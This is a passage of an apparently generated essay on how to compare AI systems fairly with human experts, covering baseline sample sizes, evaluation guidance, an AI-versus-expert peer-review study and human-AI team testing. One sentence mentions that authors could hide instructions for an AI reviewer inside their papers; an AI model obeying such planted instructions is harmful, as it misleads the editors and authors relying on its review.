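|---|---|
| Only the people who took part | −0.6 to 8.6 points |
| The profession, from a sample of ten people | −1.9 to 9.9 points |
| The profession, from a sample of two people | −5.5 to 13.5 points |

Adding cases doesn't solve this problem, because with two people the margin of error would still be about 8 points even if they answered an unlimited number of cases. *AppSci-Bench* used two people per task, so it is much weaker evidence about a profession than about the people it tested.

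### What published guidance leaves out

Existing guidance covers many of these steps but contains little about maturity. The most detailed advice on measuring people comes from Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. They recommend designing the test around the differences between human and machine cognition, giving both sides matching trials, and following good practice in psychology, including pilot tests, fair pay, attention checks and participants from outside the research team.

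Cowley and colleagues tried this with learning from a single example. They showed 134 people computer-generated nonsense objects, so that nobody could benefit from prior familiarity, and provided blurred reminders, so that memory wouldn't limit the scores. People saw five examples of each of five classes and one example of a new class, then sorted further objects into the classes. On hard trials, they recognised the new class 70% of the time, compared with 37% for an image-recognition program. The program did better on the other five classes, scoring 80% to people's 72%.

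The human side of this study is exemplary, but the machine side was a basic program that performed poorly when it had five examples of some classes and one of another. Its failure on the new class is weak evidence of what a better-developed program could do. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that their framework deals with bias in measuring people and that bias in measuring machines needs attention too. The framework has no step for stating either side's stage of development. They also suggest leaving out trials that people may find too difficult or frustrating, which can keep participants engaged but conflicts with sampling cases as they arise.

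*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. For a human baseline, this includes the participants' qualifications and recruitment, the time and tools they had, what motivated them and how their test differed from the AI's. Poorly motivated experts score too low, which makes the AI look more dangerous than it is.

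Some items do concern the AI's maturity. Developers should say how the tested version differs from the released one and predict how performance will change in the near future. But the checklist doesn't cover whether the AI's score or the experts' would hold up outside the test. STREAM also covers only reporting quality, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a mismatched comparison. Even clear reporting wasn't yet the norm when STREAM appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found noticeable differences between the standard and three developers' reports from that spring.

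*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of educated adults on each. Evaluators would use private, independently checked tasks and report the share of people a system outperforms on each faculty. Both sides would take the same test under the same conditions, so their stages of maturity would match.

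However, that stage is the laboratory, and the people take the test as individuals, without the colleagues, records and rules that make up an incumbent. A system could outperform 99% of the sample on every faculty and still do worse than a hospital department. The framework states that its tests can't replace evaluations of a system in the work it will do, but it doesn't explain how to run those evaluations.

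*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to filling that gap, with an "evaluation contract" for systems already in use. Evaluators would state what event they are counting, what opportunities it had to happen, what conditions their claim covers and how the data came about. The paper's examples come from automated driving, where the RAVE checklist already sets similar rules. The contract would prevent many mismatches in field data, but it doesn't help with laboratory scores.

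Guidance is most needed for laboratory scores, because evaluators still rely mainly on automated tests under controlled conditions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that the medical reporting guidelines, including DECIDE-AI, don't directly apply when researchers only test an off-the-shelf model's abilities. They consider a sound human comparison necessary but not sufficient for interpreting such a test when readers would expect one.

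### A strong human baseline

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) shows how much care can go into a human baseline. The study compared AI with experts at peer review, in which researchers comment on a colleague's unpublished paper. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and often rushed, so AI might beat them only because they were short of time. King and Worthington instead used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen outside experts to give authors detailed advice before they submit to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality as high or very high.

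The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received the same instructions as the experts and no tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. Reporting both conditions shows readers how much the extra preparation contributed.

GPT-5.5, from a different developer, judged each pair of reviews twice, with the order reversed the second time. A review won only if it was chosen both times. *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the AI with web search won 132 of 134 comparisons and that the other two had no consistent winner. Three former journal editors chose the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgments. Turner notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) that the editors didn't know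 one review in each pair came from an AI. The AI also kept its lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length and when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

A separate check against the papers found that 57 of 1,039 assessments in the AI's reviews were wrong (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 in the experts' (15.9%). The check used the AI reviews written without tools, so web search can't explain the difference.

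Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports three weaknesses: nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model generated the categories for judging reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. But Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, says the seven categories were rapidPeer's own and the AI judge only decided which ones applied to each paper. The editors' overall preferences are also separate from the AI judge's category scores. The editors' possible lack of expertise is a more serious problem, because they hadn't read the papers. They could tell which review seemed more useful, but often not which was right. The error check partly makes up for this.

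The study also has a stage mismatch. The experts' reviews are field performance, because they wrote them for real authors as part of a working service. The AI's reviews are laboratory performance, because King and Worthington generated them for the study and no author had to rely on them. The AI's performance may drop only slightly in the field, since it read the same real papers as the experts. But authors who expected an AI reviewer could write to please it or hide instructions for it in the text, and this study couldn't measure either effect.

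King and Worthington also didn't test whether authors wrote better papers after reading the AI's reviews, which is the purpose of the service, or whether AI can help editors decide what to publish. The results may not apply outside the social sciences, and they don't show what would happen if most journals relied on the same few models. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, but the result is unfavorable to a service that sells human reviews. The study provides strong evidence that AI can write better feedback than well-paid experts on papers like these, and the AI's lead over ordinary journal reviewers may well be larger.

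### Would this take too long for fast-changing systems?

Critics could reasonably object that careful comparison protocols are too slow and expensive, since developers may release a new model before the comparison is finished. The objection is strongest for randomised field trials such as Sweden's mammography trial, which had to test one version of its software for years.

Much of the protocol takes only an afternoon, though: stating the claim, naming the stages, recording the version and limiting the conclusion. The human side is usually the expensive part. In TasteVal, the test of research judgement, an expert's run cost about 32 times as much as the AI's.

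Researchers can reuse the human baseline when they test a new model. The rapidPeer reviews took seven years to accumulate, but a new model could review the same 124 papers quickly. For a fair comparison, the cases must stay out of the new model's training data, and graders should score the old human answers and new AI answers mixed together, without knowing which is which. Even then, the human baseline slowly goes out of date. A hospital can also run several versions of a model on the same live cases without showing clinicians the output, which avoids a separate trial for each version.

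Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest other ways to save money on tests that involve people, such as sharing platforms and outsourcing recruitment, as clinical trials do. They would also use AI models to simulate human participants in early rounds, but warn that the simulations probably don't reproduce human fatigue and biases well. That makes simulated participants a particularly poor guide to how people perform in the field, because fatigue is one of the differences between a working day and a test. Kulveit and colleagues would reserve studies with real participants mainly for systems close to release.

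A developer who cannot do even this should make a smaller claim. For example, a developer who has time only for stored cases can publish the result and label it a laboratory result.

### Should researchers test teams instead?

Kulveit and colleagues object more fundamentally that contests between AI and people measure the wrong thing. Benchmarks steer development, so testing AI alone encourages companies to build systems that replace people. Such testing also gives little credit for asking a good question or admitting doubt, which would help a human partner. They cite research showing that a more accurate AI can make a team of humans and AI perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. They want researchers to ask how much more people can achieve with AI than without it.

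Testing how well people perform with AI is often more useful than testing AI alone, since most medical AI and coding tools work alongside people. But AI still needs testing alone. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and use self-driving cars as their example, since a driverless car has no human driver to work with. Similarly, a patient choosing between a chatbot and a long wait for a doctor needs to know how well the chatbot performs without a doctor.

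Tests of human-AI teams need the same protocol, because teams can also be at different stages of maturity. In the diagnosis experiments, for example, the doctors were mostly new to their AI tools.

The best design tests people alone, AI alone and both together. Without the first two tests, a team's success might be due entirely to the people or entirely to the AI. The Peer Review Congress describes such a study, in which 60 reviewers and several AI systems assessed papers separately and in combination, and 73 other participants rated the reviews. The organisers told half the raters that AI might be involved, which makes it possible to check whether that knowledge affects the ratings.

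In *AppSci-Bench*, the human participants could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model they were competing against, so the "human" scores are team scores. The better of two human attempts beat the average of three AI attempts on most tasks. This doesn't show that adding a person helps, because the human side would win this comparison about 71% of the time even if both sides were equally good and their scores varied in the same way.
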